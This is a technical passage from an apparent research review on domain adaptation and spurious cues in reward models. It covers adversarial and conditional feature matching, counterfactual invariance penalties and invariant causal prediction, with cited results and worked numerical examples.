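### Unstable training and distorted features

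Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) ran the clearest test on a pretrained language model in *UDALM*. They trained BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They used each product type as the source for each of the other three, giving 12 pairs.

Adversarial adaptation has been compared with two methods based on predicting hidden words. The first continues BERT's pretraining on unlabelled target reviews before ordinary training on the source. The second, UDALM, does the same but also continues the word prediction on target reviews while the model learns sentiment from the source.

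| Training | Average target accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.93% | 0.65 |
| Extra pretraining on target, then ordinary training | 90.78% | 0.67 |
| Extra pretraining on target, then adversarial adaptation | 87.68% | 1.53 |
| UDALM | 91.74% | 0.38 |

Adversarial adaptation did worse than ordinary training on all 12 pairs. It compares even less favourably with the model in the second row. Both models started from the same extra pretraining, so replacing ordinary training with the adversarial version lowered performance by about 3 points.

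Karouzos and colleagues found the adversarial version unstable even after tuning the weight on its domain loss, and had to retune it whenever the setup changed. They also saw it reach a trivial solution. The domain classifier is meant to end up wrong half the time, but the training objective pushes the network to raise the classifier's error as far as possible. The error can reach 100%, with every source review labelled "target" and every target review labelled "source". The two domains are then as easy to separate as before, since a new classifier trained on the same representation would get them all right.

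Better engineering can fix much of this. BERT-DAAT, another adversarial method for BERT, averaged 90.12% on the same 12 pairs, slightly above ordinary training but below extra pretraining alone. None of the comparisons described so far tested a Wasserstein critic like DIAL's, so their evidence about instability may not apply to DIAL. But such a critic does not protect against unequal class shares or misaligned classes.

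In the UDALM experiments, Karouzos and colleagues also computed the proxy A-distance between source and target for each model, to test whether a smaller distance goes with higher accuracy. Adversarial adaptation and extra pretraining reduced the distance to similar levels, but their accuracies differed by 3 points. UDALM had the highest accuracy, although it barely reduced the distance compared with ordinary training. Source error was a better predictor of target error, as models with lower source error also had lower target error.

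Two-dimensional plots showed that adversarial adaptation had pulled source and target reviews tightly together while distorting the rest of the representation. It may have aligned some positive reviews with negative ones. But its error on source reviews was also higher, and the interval example with reversed labels showed that misalignment alone would not cause that. So at least some of the loss in accuracy probably came from discarding information about sentiment.

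UDALM's success has limits. When Sagawa and colleagues continued pretraining a BERT-style model on unlabelled product reviews, performance did not improve (53.9 with it, 54.2 without). They suggest that the original pretraining text already resembled the reviews. Their domains also differed by reviewer rather than by product.

### When pretrained features leave little to gain

Matching feature distributions helps little if a pretrained model already represents both domains well. In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) trained large pretrained language models on several labelled domains and tested them on a new one. Adversarial training changed the models' representations but had little effect on their performance, which they took as a sign that the models were already fairly robust to a change of domain.

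Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, revisited the question with newer models. They took frozen text representations from three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and from FinBERT, a small model pretrained on financial text. They trained a small network on each model's representations to classify sentiment in Yelp and Amazon reviews, with and without matching feature distributions, and tested it on movie reviews and financial news.

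Performance is measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. On movie reviews, a given model's scores differed by at most 0.006 across all combinations of losses, and no form of matching beat plain training. Scores on financial news varied much more.

| Training loss | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
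| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| With adversarial adaptation | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| With MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| With both | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| With a contrastive loss on source labels | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

Tran and colleagues propose that matching helps when the pretrained model doesn't cover the target and hurts when it already does. The 0.6B model and FinBERT fit this pattern. The 8B model does not, because it started low and gained nothing.

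The financial test set has only 93 sentences, so FinBERT's drop under adversarial adaptation amounts to roughly ten sentences. Most of the reported scores come from a single run. Matching used the test sentences themselves as unlabelled data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

Because the smallest model started from a low score, its gain probably exaggerates how much it learned about finance from matching. Since 61% of the sentences are positive, always answering "positive" would score 0.38 and always answering "negative" would score 0.28. The model's starting score of 0.309 suggests it gave nearly every sentence the same label. Matching may have helped largely by moving the cutoff between the classes, which would not change how a reward model ranks responses. The contrastive loss, which pulls source examples of the same class together but does not match the domains, produced most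 of the same gain.

Research on images also suggests that pretraining matters more than the choice of adaptation method. *PAS* (2026), which tries to predict target accuracy before any adaptation, cites a 2022 comparison in which the best pretrained models beat the best adaptation methods without using any target data. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), a new method combining adversarial and contrastive training had its clearest advantage when the network was trained from scratch. When the networks started from pretrained weights and were trained on one source, a standard vision transformer scored higher than the new method.

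But weak features don't guarantee that matching will help. *PAS* also cites a 2023 study of transfer from synthetic to real images, in which no adaptation method beat ordinary training when the models weren't pretrained. Adaptation may help only when features are good enough to align the right classes but not so good that ordinary training already transfers.

DIAL's translation test could fall in this middle range. Gemma-2b is a small model trained mainly on English, so it had room to improve in Korean and Thai. A larger multilingual model might have less to gain.

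### Reward models without matching

For a new language, the simplest alternative to matching is to use the source reward model unchanged. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on ratings of summaries in six languages and on chat conversations in three. They then used each one to improve a language model writing in a different language, either through reinforcement learning or by sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

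Human judges preferred the improved model's answers to those the same language model gave before this step in up to 70% of cases or slightly more, where 50% would mean no improvement. Across all 30 pairs of different languages in the summary task, with an AI judge and the sampling method, the average win rate was 58.8%. When Wu and colleagues instead translated the training data and trained a reward model in the target language, the average was 57.5%.

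These gains came from reward models with unimpressive accuracy. On chat data, some did worse than a rule that always picks the longer response, or always the shorter one. Agreement between human raters is also low on these tasks, which limited how accurate the models could be. More surprisingly, a reward model's accuracy in the target language barely predicted how much it would improve the language model there, with a rank correlation of about 0.1.

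This makes DIAL's advantage in translation harder to interpret. Wu and Choudhury's ordinary training is the same kind of direct transfer, and DIAL was 4 points more accurate. We don't know whether that gain would lead to a better Korean language model, because Wu and Choudhury did not use the translated reward models to train one.

Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to favour particular words, which a language model can exploit when writing in the same language but rarely produces when writing in another. Their direct evidence is weak, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. If the explanation is right, matching could remove some of this accidental protection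 by giving an English cue a Korean counterpart.

Wu and colleagues worked with fairly well-resourced languages and assumed that a good answer in one language is also good in another. They expect less transfer on questions where cultures differ. Marginal matching also provides no way to determine what people want on those questions.

### Creating preferences for the target

Constantinos Karouzos led both UDALM and a 2026 study of preference tuning under domain shift. The 2026 study compares five training objectives and several adaptation strategies, none of which matches distributions. Three of the objectives, including direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from a fixed set of preferences. The other two, PPO and GRPO, are reinforcement learning methods that use a reward model.

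The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's summarization results, with Reddit posts as the source domain and news articles as the target. Each number is the share of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

| Training | Reddit (source) | News (target) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on source preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO on source preferences | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO on source preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
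| DPO on a larger model's answers to source prompts | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| DPO on a larger model's answers to target prompts | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The three methods trained on source preferences all score between 58% and 60% on news. DPO drops 32 points from Reddit to news and GRPO only 4, because DPO does much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize this difference and conclude that DPO specializes too much in the source, but a small gap between domains is not by itself a reason to prefer a method.

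The last two rows use pseudo-labels, which mark the larger model's answers as preferred to the existing ones. Training on its answers to source prompts raised the win rate on news by about 5 points over ordinary DPO, and training on its answers to target prompts raised it by another 16. The larger model and its style were the same in both cases, so most of the gain came from having examples in the target domain. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labels worked nearly as well as training on all of them, with a win rate of 77.1%.

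The test somewhat favours pseudo-labels. They train the model to treat a larger model's summary as better than the reference, and the AI judge then assesses whether the trained model's summary is better than the reference. An AI judge may rate a summary higher just because it is written in the style of a large model.

The gain came with a loss of variety. On a measure of how much the meaning varies between 16 summaries of the same text, Llama scored 0.46 after supervised training on the source and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels, scores fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the objectives that use fixed preferences, but stayed at 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries followed a stock pattern that begins "The article discusses", close to the larger model's rate. The pattern appeared in about 0.2% of human references and summaries from models trained on the source.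 A reward model trained on such labels could learn to reward the pattern, which would be a new spurious cue.

A second test moved from questions on an engineering forum to questions on a cooking forum. The change of domain at first seemed to matter little because the judge applied the same standard of helpfulness to both forums and so missed part of the difference between them. The models often answered cooking questions like engineers, for example by treating a roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat, and the judge still rated these answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for the forum, the win rate of DPO trained on engineering preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of DPO with cooking pseudo-labels rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

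## Matching within chosen and rejected responses, and against a named cue

Marginal matching fails on the numerical example because the opening phrase is equally common in every domain. Among chosen responses, however, the phrase appears in 90% in source A and 10% in the target, while 75% are correct in both. Conditional matching makes the distribution of representations the same across domains, separately for chosen and rejected responses, so in this example it would keep correctness and drop the phrase.

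However, comparing chosen responses across domains requires knowing which responses people chose in the target domain, and a developer with enough of those labels could simply train on them. Researchers have therefore tried to substitute estimates of the missing labels, extra labelled sources, or measurements of the cue itself.

### Estimating the missing labels

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define the goal as follows. A representation $Z$ satisfies *generalized label shift* if

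$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every label } y.$$

Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw text, while here only the representation has to satisfy it. The condition is compatible with different shares of good responses in the two domains, the case in which a perfect marginal match forces errors. Any predictor $\hat Y$ built on such a representation satisfies

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\le 2\max_y P_S(\hat Y\neq y\mid Y=y).$$

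The right-hand side is twice the source error rate on the class with the higher error rate, which a developer can measure. For correctness alone, it is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, which equals the sum of the source and target errors. But a developer can't check the condition itself without target labels.

The developer can estimate the share of each class in the target. Suppose half of the source responses are good, and a model labels 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones "good". If the condition holds, these rates are the same in the target. When the model labels 76% of target responses "good", the true share of good responses $p$ satisfies $0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.76$, so $p=0.8$. Unlike a simple count of the model's predictions, this calculation corrects for the model's errors. The developer can then weight the source responses to match the estimated share. Tachet des Combes and colleagues repeat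 the estimate after every pass through the data and match the target to the reweighted source.

The reweighted match is necessary for generalized label shift but not sufficient on its own. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it is sufficient if the representation space can be divided into regions, one per class, so that every example of a class falls in that class's region in *both* domains. That assumption rules out reversed alignment.

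In preference pairs, chosen and rejected responses are equally common in both domains, so all the weights equal 1 and the method reduces to marginal matching. It can help only with pools of single responses, such as DIAL's target data.

Reweighting helps when class shares differ. On 100 digit-recognition tasks with different class shares, the reweighted version of Ganin and colleagues' adversarial network beat the original every time, by 6.6 points on average. Using the true class shares instead of estimates raised the gain to 8.1 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they use the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Similar variants did less well in Garg and colleagues' wider comparison.

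### Comparing several labelled sources

A developer with two or more labelled sources can conditionally match those sources to each other and hope that the result carries over to the target. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature a *conditionally invariant component* if its distribution given the label is the same in every source and in the target. The standard method for finding such features, the conditional invariance penalty, minimizes the average error over the sources plus a penalty on differences between the sources' feature distributions within each class.

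The penalty can solve the numerical example without any target data. The phrase is on 90% of the chosen responses in source A and 80% in source B, while correctness is at 75% in both, so the penalty falls only on the phrase. But the penalty has to be strong because A and B are so similar. Suppose it is the Wasserstein distance between A and B, averaged over chosen and rejected responses, and the network can keep or drop features but not rescale them. Dropping the phrase removes a distance of 0.10 but raises the average loss on the pooled data from 0.35 to 0.56, so the network drops it only if the penalty's weight exceeds about 2.1. Under marginal matching, a weight of 0.12 was enough for the network to drop correctness.

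Real representations can vary in many directions. Wu and colleagues show that, in a model where labels cause features and the shifts are linear, the number of sources must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in which the domains shift. With only a few labelled forums, many spurious cues could pass the test by accident.

A feature that does cause preferences can also fail conditional matching. Suppose that every pair in forum 1 has one correct and one wrong response, while in forum 2 half of the pairs are like that and the other half have two correct responses. When only one response is correct, people on both forums choose it 75% of the time. The share of chosen responses that are correct is then 75% in forum 1 and 87.5% in forum 2, so conditional matching would penalize correctness even though everyone judges by the same standard. This happens because conditional matching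 compares how often responses are correct given the choice, which depends on the mix of pairs, while the forums share how people choose given which responses are correct.

Conditional matching is better suited to data in which the label causes the features, as when the digit a person means to write determines the pixels. In preference data, the text usually causes the choice. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, show how much the causal direction matters for matching in general by working out the exact squared error of several linear methods in three small models. In their analysis, marginal matching requires the average prediction to be the same in the source and the target.

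| Model | Best linear rule with target labels | Ordinary training on source | Marginal matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the label | 0.200 | 0.200 | 16.333 |
| Label causes the features | 0.040 | 2.600 | 0.086 |
| Label causes the features, and its own average shifts | 0.040 | 0.200 | 4.066 |

In the first model, the label is the sum of two features plus noise. Both features average 1 in the source and −1 in the target, so the label's average falls from 2 to −2. Matching forces the average prediction to stay at 2, which is 4 too high and adds 16 to the squared error. A constant error like this would cancel in a comparison of two responses, but matching also makes the weights wrong. It reduces the weight on each true cause from 1 to ⅓ and puts a weight of −⅔ on a third feature that has no effect on the label. If two labelled sources differed in this way, conditional matching would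 also exclude the two causes, because their averages at any given label differ between the sources.

### Stable features as stand-ins for target labels

A developer who has some conditionally invariant features can use them in place of the missing target labels. Chen and Bühlmann use them to remove the part of each feature that the label explains, then match what is left between source and target. Wu and colleagues instead match the joint distribution of the new features and the invariant ones.

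In the numerical example, the developer would first identify correctness by comparing A with B, then check how the phrase relates to correctness in the unlabelled target responses. The correct response contains the phrase in 70% of source A pairs but only 30% of target pairs, so joint matching rejects the phrase. This improves on marginal matching because it uses the only visible sign in the target that the phrase's role has changed.

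In the simplest version of their theorem, Wu and colleagues prove that joint matching produces conditionally invariant features when the features are linear, the label causes the features, the classes are balanced, and the average of the stand-in differs between classes. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting features are causal. A network that recorded "phrase present" in source A and "phrase absent" in the target would pass the joint test and be 90% accurate in the target.

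The stand-in can also reveal that another model is failing. If $h_{\text{inv}}$ is a classifier built on invariant features and the class shares don't change, every model $h$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ge\varepsilon_S(h)+\big[P_T(h\neq h_{\text{inv}})-P_S(h\neq h_{\text{inv}})\big]-2\,\varepsilon_S(h_{\text{inv}}).$$

A developer can compute the whole right-hand side without target labels. For the model from ordinary training on source A, with correctness as the stand-in, it equals 0.10 + (0.70 − 0.30) − 0.50 = 0, while the true target error is 0.90. The bound is useless here because correctness fails to predict a quarter of the choices. Wu and colleagues suggest applying it only to examples where the invariant classifier is confident, but human choices are often noisy even when one answer is clearly better.

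They tested these methods on simulated data in which the label causes the features. The table gives target accuracy for two of the settings. In the first, every feature shifts. In the second, three of the nine features are stable, and the share of one class falls from 50% in the sources to 10% in the target.

| Method | Every feature shifts | Some stable features, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one source | 56.1% | 57.4% |
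| Marginal matching | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Conditional matching between sources | 55.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with estimated class weights | 54.0% | 90.4% |
| Joint matching | 86.8% | 70.6% |
| Training on target labels | 89.0% | 92.9% |

Conditional matching does no better than ordinary training when there is no stable feature to find. With class weights, it scored 90.4% on the target, where always choosing the larger class would score 90%. The same model scored 50.3% on the balanced sources, so it was evidently giving nearly every example the same answer.

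Two further settings include features whose relation to the label flips between domains. Of the 18 features, six have averages that shift between domains, six are stable, and six are positively related to the label in half of the domains and negatively in the other half. The flipping features have a quarter of the noise of the stable ones, which makes them the easiest for a model to rely on. Marginal matching used a single source domain, chosen to resemble the target in its shifting features but to have the opposite relation between the flipping features and the label. Wu and colleagues report that joint matching did better than marginal matching when flipping features were present.

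### Invariance to a cue that the developer can name

Developers often know which cue worries them. If they can measure it in every response, they don't need a second domain. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal in terms of what would have happened to the same text. Let $Z$ be the cue and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been if the cue had been $z$, including any changes that the cue would have caused elsewhere in the text. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

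$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so a developer can't check this directly. But counterfactual invariance has a statistical consequence that ordinary data can reveal, and the consequence depends on how the cue and the label came to be related. Veitch and colleagues prove three cases:

1. If the label causes the text, $f(X)$ is independent of the cue *given the label*.
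2. If the text causes the label, and the cue and the label share a hidden cause, $f(X)$ is independent of the cue outright.
3. If the text causes the label, and the link arises because the cue and the label affected which examples entered the dataset, $f(X)$ is independent of the cue given the label. This case also requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text affected by the cue add nothing about the label once the cue and the rest of the text are known.

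A training penalty can encourage either kind of independence. The marginal penalty uses MMD to compare the model's outputs for texts with and without the cue. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label.

Preference data usually belong to the second or third case, because people read the text before they choose. A hidden cause could arise on a website that shows which company's model wrote each response. If users favor a famous company, and its model often uses a certain opening phrase, the phrase will correlate with their choices even if nobody cares about it. Selection would occur if a developer filtered the pairs after people had chosen.

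Selection could have produced exactly the distribution of source A. This would happen if someone added the phrase to one response in each pair at random, annotators ignored it, and the developer then kept every pair with the phrase on the chosen response but only one in nine of the others. The conditional penalty is also appropriate in the original story, where someone adds the phrase after the choice, because the choice determines where the phrase goes.

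In source A, correctness incurs the marginal penalty but not the conditional one. Among all responses with the phrase, 70% are correct, compared with 30% of those without it. A model that scored only correctness would therefore give higher average scores to responses with the phrase, which would increase its marginal penalty. Within the chosen responses, 75% are correct whether or not they contain the phrase, and within the rejected responses, 25% are correct in both cases, so the conditional penalty on correctness is zero.

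If correctness and the phrase are the only features, exact conditional independence leaves only scores that depend on correctness alone. Source A alone is then enough to reach 75% accuracy in the target. Exact marginal independence leaves only constant scores and scores that depend on which of two groups a response belongs to. One group contains responses that are correct with the phrase or wrong without it, and the other contains the rest. Both responses in every pair belong to the same group, so the model always gives them the same score and can't rank them.

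The conditional penalty is not always safer. The table compares source A with two other ways a cue might become linked to people's choices. In the company example, correctness and the phrase are unrelated. Users choose a correct response from the famous company 95% of the time, but they choose the other company's response 60% of the time when it is the only correct one. In the last row, one of the two responses comes from the stronger language model, which makes fewer errors and uses more bullet points. Annotators choose the correct response 75% of the time, regardless of bullet points.

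| Origin of the link | Correct, with cue / without (all responses) | Correct, with cue / without (chosen responses) | Penalty that leaves correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added after the choice, or pairs selected by it | 70% / 30% | 75% / 75% | Conditional |
| Users favor a company whose model uses the phrase | 50% / 50% | 70% / 92% | Marginal |
| A stronger model is more often correct and uses bullet points | 70% / 30% | 88% / 56% | Neither |

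The last row is probably the most common in practice. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes too much when the cue shares a cause with the parts of the text it doesn't affect. Ordinary training would do better in that row, provided the representation measures correctness well. The first and last rows have the same 70% overlap between correctness and the cue, so a developer can't choose a penalty from the overlap and has to know how the data came about.

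When the penalty fits, there is a guarantee for target domains that have the same causal structure and label shares as the source and differ only in how the hidden cause or the selection links the cue to the label. In the first and third cases, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the source also has the lowest loss among such predictors in the target. The second case needs further assumptions, including that the hidden cause's effect adds to the effect of the text. The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other. If people want longer answers in every domain, a predictor that ignores length will do worse than one that uses it.

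### A reward model with both penalties

Wang and colleagues applied these penalties to reward models. They derived the marginal penalty from a causal graph in which the cue directly affects annotators' choices, and tested the conditional penalty as a variant. For a cue with many values, such as length, they sorted responses into bins and penalized differences between every pair of bins.

The clearest result comes from the experiment with the phrase "Yes, you are right." The table compares language models trained against the three kinds of reward model.

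| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The way the data was built explains the order. The phrase was placed according to which response was chosen, with 80% of its occurrences in chosen responses. Imagine an ideal reward model that ignores the phrase and scores every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% would score 1, compared with 20% of those without it. The marginal penalty would penalize the ideal model for this difference, which can be reduced only by making the model worse at recognizing the better response or by lowering the scores of responses with the phrase. The conditional penalty would be zero, because all chosen responses would score 1 and all rejected responses 0, with or without the phrase.

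The measure exaggerates the drop in the phrase's use, because a prompt counts as a success even if 49 of its 50 answers contain the phrase. If every prompt had the same rate, 19.78% would correspond to the phrase appearing in about 97% of all answers, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. Rates surely varied between prompts, so the true reduction may be much larger, but we can't tell from the reported figures. The phrase was also accurate in this dataset, because the users in the prompts suggested the correct answer and said they weren't sure. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can remove a habitual phrase, not whether it can stop a model from endorsing false beliefs.

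In another experiment, Wang and colleagues turned reviews into preference pairs, with the review as the prompt and the words "positive" and "negative" as the two responses. They filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, which encouraged the model to associate the concept with praise. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how strongly the model tends to give one answer when the concept is present.

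| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Marginal: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty had the lowest average bias on all three datasets, perhaps because the marginal penalty can miss a model's reliance on the concept here. The concept is in the review, so both responses in a pair share it. Suppose a model scores "positive" at 1 and "negative" at 0 when a review mentions food, and does the reverse otherwise. Half of its scores are 1 and half are 0 whether or not the review mentions food, so the marginal penalty doesn't detect this reliance. The conditional penalty detects it because the model gives low scores to the chosen responses for negative reviews that mention food.

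On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty cut accuracy by 16 points, leaving it not far above chance. A model that answers almost at random has little bias of any kind, so its low bias score there isn't evidence that the penalty worked. The ordinary model's accuracy of about 70% is also surprisingly low for such a simple task. Unstable reinforcement learning may explain some of the differences between methods.

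The marginal penalty reduced average discrimination more than the conditional penalty did. Wang and colleagues selected about 35,600 examples from Anthropic's preference data that mention age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 demographic groups. They measured how much these attributes affected the trained language models' yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to prioritize a patient for a transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty. When only a name suggested the person's gender, the effect of gender was larger with the conditional penalty (0.264) than with the ordinary reward model (0.181).

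If demographic terms are mostly unrelated to which response is better, the marginal penalty should not damage the useful features. The conditional penalty then loses its main advantage. It also has fewer examples for each comparison, because it compares 60 groups separately within the chosen and rejected responses.

Both matching penalties gave higher win rates at a given response length than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. Stronger matching penalties also ranked shorter responses higher. They may have removed some length that people wanted.

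### Independence without invariance

A model can pass the independence test without being counterfactually invariant. In an example from Source A, a response gets one score if correctness and the phrase are both present or both absent, and another if only one is present. This score is independent of the phrase, yet adding or removing the phrase changes it for every response.

In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing a cue would change a prediction. In their simplest case, the cue is present or absent and the prediction is 0 or 1, so each example must be one of four types: always 0, always 1, the same as the cue, or the opposite of the cue. Suppose that half of the predictions are 1 whether or not the cue is present, so that the prediction and the cue are independent. The data would look the same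 if half of the examples were always 0 and half always 1, so that changing the cue changed no predictions, or if half followed the cue and half opposed it, so that changing the cue changed every prediction. Any mixture of the two would also produce the same data.

The conditional penalty has the same gap. A reward model could favor the phrase in answers to legal questions and penalize it equally in answers to science questions. If the two topics are equally common, and the phrase goes with the choice equally often in both, the effects cancel within both the chosen and the rejected responses.

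They also prove that when all variables are discrete, an invariant function can in almost every causal model use only variables that the cue does not affect. If the cue affects everything, only a constant function is invariant. This is a serious problem for length, because lengthening a response changes nearly every other property of the text. It is less of a problem for a fixed phrase that an editor can delete. The result also concerns exact invariance, and a developer may accept a very small effect.

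The best evidence against this pessimism came two years earlier, from Veitch and colleagues, who had themselves pointed out that independence was not sufficient. They altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews in a way that correlated with the rating, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx" in some reviews, and trained BERT to predict whether each review was positive or negative. Then they switched the alteration in each test review and counted how often the prediction changed. With the conditional penalty, the rate fell to 1.4%, with little loss of accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and reaching low sensitivity that way greatly reduced accuracy. The conditional penalty was the right one for these data because reviewers write the text to explain a rating they have already decided on.

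Veitch and colleagues also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, in tasks where sentiment should not matter. The penalty that fitted the causal structure again made predictions more stable. When the label came before the text, the marginal penalty was the wrong one and made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

These results are consistent with Fawkes and Evans, who show which models independence allows, not which ones training produces. When the phrase predicts the choice equally well in both topics, training is unlikely to produce a model that rewards it on legal questions and penalizes it on science questions, because such a model loses more on one topic than it gains on the other. Training can favor such a model when the phrase is more reliable in one topic, because the gain there can then exceed the loss in the other. A low penalty on real preference data is therefore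 weak evidence of invariance, and switching the cue in a sample of responses and scoring them again is a much better test. For cues that are easy to edit, developers can also train the reward model on the edited responses.

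## Invariant causal prediction

A penalty against a named cue helps only if the developer knows which cue to name. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) instead uses a list of candidate features and labelled data from two or more environments to infer which features cause the label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* for general statistical problems, such as finding which genes regulate which others.

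### The rule and its guarantee

Let $S^*$ be the set of all direct causes of a label $Y$. Given those causes, the label has the same probabilities in every environment:

$$P^e(Y\mid X_{S^*}=x)=P^f(Y\mid X_{S^*}=x)\quad\text{for all environments } e,f.$$

The environments may differ in how common each feature is and in how the features affect each other, but the label must arise from its direct causes in the same way in every environment. For preferences, this means that people on every forum respond the same way to the same causal features. The developer does not need to know what changed between the environments.

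Other sets of features may have the same property by accident, so Peters and colleagues use a cautious rule:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test whether the label's relation to that subset is the same in all environments. Use a significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output only the features that belong to every kept subset.

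The output $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee has a short proof. The true set $S^*$ has the invariance property, so a valid test keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the test keeps $S^*$, every feature common to all kept sets must be in $S^*$. The method needs no correction for the number of tests, and the guarantee holds even if the environments are nearly identical, although the output may then be empty.

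In simulations with 100 kinds of linear model, ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%. Every other method reached 40% or more for some kinds of model. ICP was less successful at finding the whole set of causes, and did best at this in 23 of the 100 cases.

ICP can find every cause only if the environments differ in the right ways. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, ICP identifies all the direct causes if, for each feature, some environment changes that feature alone, for example by shifting its average. One additional environment can also be enough if it randomly changes the noise in all the features at once. Changing an effect of the label only rules that effect out as a cause.

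Marginal matching makes $P(\text{features})$ the same across domains and doesn't constrain $P(\text{choice}\mid\text{features})$, while ICP does the reverse. Unlike marginal matching, ICP therefore doesn't penalize answer quality for being more common on one forum. It also handles the case where conditional matching failed, in which some pairs on one forum contain two correct responses. People who see the same combination of correct and wrong responses choose in the same way on both forums, so correctness passes ICP's test.

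### Sources A and B

The numerical example has two features, correctness and the opening phrase, so there are four subsets to test. For each subset, the table shows how often people choose response 1, given the pair's values for the features in that subset.

| Subset | What it records | Source A | Source B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | 50% | 50% | Passes |
| Correctness | Response 1 is correct | 75% | 75% | Passes |
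| Phrase | Response 1 has the phrase | 90% | 80% | Fails |
| Both | Response 1 is correct and has the phrase | 96% | 92% | Fails |
| Both | Response 1 is correct, response 2 has the phrase | 25% | 43% | Fails |

The test detects the difference between sources that pooling them hides. With 200 pairs from each source, the 10-point gap for the phrase is already 2.8 standard errors. Correctness alone passes the test, and both subsets that contain the phrase fail.

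But the empty set passes too. Its intersection with $\{\text{correctness}\}$ is empty, so ICP returns no features. It rules out the phrase but does not establish that correctness is a cause. This fits the theory, because sources A and B differ only in where the phrase goes, and the phrase is an effect of the choice.

### Why randomized pairs always give an empty answer

More varied sources would not fix this if the two responses appear in random order. The following argument does not come from Peters and colleagues, so readers should check it.

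Suppose a fair coin, tossed independently of the texts and the choice, decides whether the chosen response is recorded as response 1 or response 2. Then $P^e(Y=1)=\tfrac12$ in every environment $e$. With no features at all, the label has the same distribution everywhere, so the hypothesis for the empty set is true. A valid test keeps the empty set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the output is empty. Hence

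$$P(\hat S=\varnothing)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

whatever people's preferences are, and however many pairs, features and environments the developer has.

Peters and colleagues give a related example, in which two experiments fix the causes at exactly their usual average and the empty set passes the invariance test. Randomizing the order of the two responses has a similar effect, because each feature becomes a difference between response 1 and response 2 that averages zero in every environment.

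Recording the chosen response first in every pair doesn't help, because every label is then 1. Splitting the pairs into single responses marked "chosen" or "rejected" doesn't help either, because half the responses are chosen in every environment.

Randomizing the order of the responses also makes one of the simpler tests useless. For yes-or-no labels, Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one logistic model to all the data and checking whether its average error (the label minus the predicted probability) is the same in each environment. In a Bradley-Terry model, swapping the two responses flips the sign of this error, so on randomized pairs the average is zero for every subset, and even the phrase passes. The developer has to compare fitted weights or win rates instead, as in the table.

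### Ways around the empty answer

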